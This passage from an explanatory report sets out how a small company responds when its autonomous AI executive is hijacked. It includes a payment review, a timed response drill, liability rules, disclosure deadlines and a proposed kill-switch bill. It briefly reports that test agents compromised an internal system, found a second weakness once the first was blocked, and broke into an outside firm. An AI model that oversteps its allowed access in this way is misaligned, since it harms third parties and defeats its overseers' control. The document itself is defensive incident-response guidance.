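Meanwhile, the finance manager reviews everything the AI executive did since the suspected start of the takeover. She checks each payment on the bank's list against a delivery. Ten working days would produce 300 payments, which would take 50 hours to check at ten minutes each, so she starts with new payees and large sums. She then checks changed supplier records before anyone pays the next bill. Contracts and orders are also urgent because the right to cancel may run out within days. Since the executive could have made promises by email, a director should ask the main suppliers and customers what they believe the company has agreed to.

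The company should find out how the attacker got in before it brings the AI executive back. The AI should return first as an adviser, and later with control over small sums. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after it discovered that agents had compromised an internal system. It had blocked the known weakness, but the agents found another.

### A drill for the first day

The example company should rehearse all this once a year on an ordinary Tuesday. In the scenario, an attacker got into an administrator's account at the weekend and changed the carton supplier's bank details, and nobody read the alert. An outside tester and one director know the plan. No real money is lost, but the company really does cancel its credentials and work by hand until the next morning. The bank has agreed to a real freeze, because an untested one may not work.

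| Time | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The tester, as the supplier, phones the warehouse manager about an unpaid invoice for $18,400. The AI executive's report lists it as paid | He calls a director within ten minutes, without asking the executive |
| 9:10 | The finance manager checks the bank's own record and sees an unfamiliar account | Five minutes |
| 9:15 | She has the bank freeze payments and asks it to recall the $18,400 | Freeze confirmed by 9:30 |
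| 9:30 | An administrator revokes credentials from the printed list | All cancelled by 10:00 |
| 10:00 | He cuts the tools and scheduled tasks; a second administrator copies the logs and memory | Copies complete by 11:00 |
| 11:00 | A director tells staff who is in charge; the deputies log in | Everyone informed by 11:30 |
| 12:00 | The company calls its lawyer, insurer and model supplier, and prepares a report to the police | First calls finished by 13:00 |
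| 13:00 | Staff ship orders and pay urgent bills by hand | At least 80% of a normal day's orders leave |
| 15:00 | The administrators look for the earliest sign of the attack | A provisional start date by 17:00 |
| 17:00 | The directors decide whom they must inform and who is on call overnight | Written decisions by 18:00 |
| 18:00–9:00 | The person on call watches for new logins and attempted payments | Each one reported within 15 minutes |

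The tester tries every cancelled credential at 10:30 and again at midnight. If one still works, the company has found a gap in its list. At noon he asks five employees who they should take orders from. At 14:00 he phones the finance manager, claims to be a director and tells her to lift the freeze. She passes if she refuses and calls the real director.

The time from the first call to the freeze matters most. The 30-minute target would have been too slow under the original limits, because they allowed bursts.

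### Who pays for the damage

Stan wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (August 2026) that nobody could yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into another company without a human telling it to. The candidates include the firm that runs the agent, the developer of the model and whoever left the weakness open. Much of the difficulty is that many legal rules depend on what a person intended or should have foreseen, and an agent may do something that nobody intended or should have foreseen.

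The example company's more likely losses, from payments and contracts, raise older legal questions. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a US business usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment if its bank acted in good faith and followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. That rule would often cover a payment the AI executive sent with a valid credential. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in most US states, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The company could try to escape a contract with the thief because of the fraud, but an innocent supplier would have a stronger claim to be paid.

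A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling was on a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but a company that gave its software authority to act would have an even weaker excuse.

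The directors could also face claims. These are hard to win in Delaware, where courts require something close to bad faith, such as having no system of oversight or knowingly ignoring its warnings. A log full of unread alerts would help a claimant. The company may try to recover money from its model supplier, but software contracts often cap what the supplier owes, so the company should negotiate this before signing. TechTarget reports that some companies are already adding provisions such as a kill switch to their AI contracts.

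### Who must be told, and when

Public companies in the United States must report a material cyber incident, meaning one that matters to investors, on Form 8-K. The form is due within four business days of the company deciding that the incident is material, not of discovering it, according to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*. The US Attorney General can allow a delay for national security. If the example company were listed and its directors judged Tuesday's theft material on Wednesday, the form would be due the following Tuesday. A private company doesn't file the form, though state laws may require it to tell customers whose data the attacker took.

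This rule may change. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, has a petition on file to rescind it (SEC, *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*). In April 2026, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to repeal or narrow the rule (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). By late November, the SEC was reviewing its wider rules on non-financial disclosure line by line (A&O Shearman, *The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026). A listed company should therefore have its lawyer confirm the deadline each time it updates its plan.

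The European Union's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, sets shorter deadlines. An organisation it covers must send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Counted from 9:10 on Tuesday, the first two deadlines would fall at 9:10 on Wednesday and 9:10 on Friday. The directive mainly covers medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, transport and postal services. A 40-person firm that sells its own goods would probably not be covered, but its parcel carrier might be. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so the details vary by country.

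The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies that supply powerful AI systems to keep the ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and the company would then have to preserve the model and its records. The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, from firms that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The example company is far below both thresholds, but its model supplier might not be. An order against the supplier could switch off the AI executive without warning, which is another reason to have the deputies.

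In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He expects companies to do only the legal minimum. The July timeline gives his first point some support, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened at least a week before OpenAI knew of its part in it. The bill might not have applied, since it excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test.

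Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was pressing for a vote before the end of the session. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
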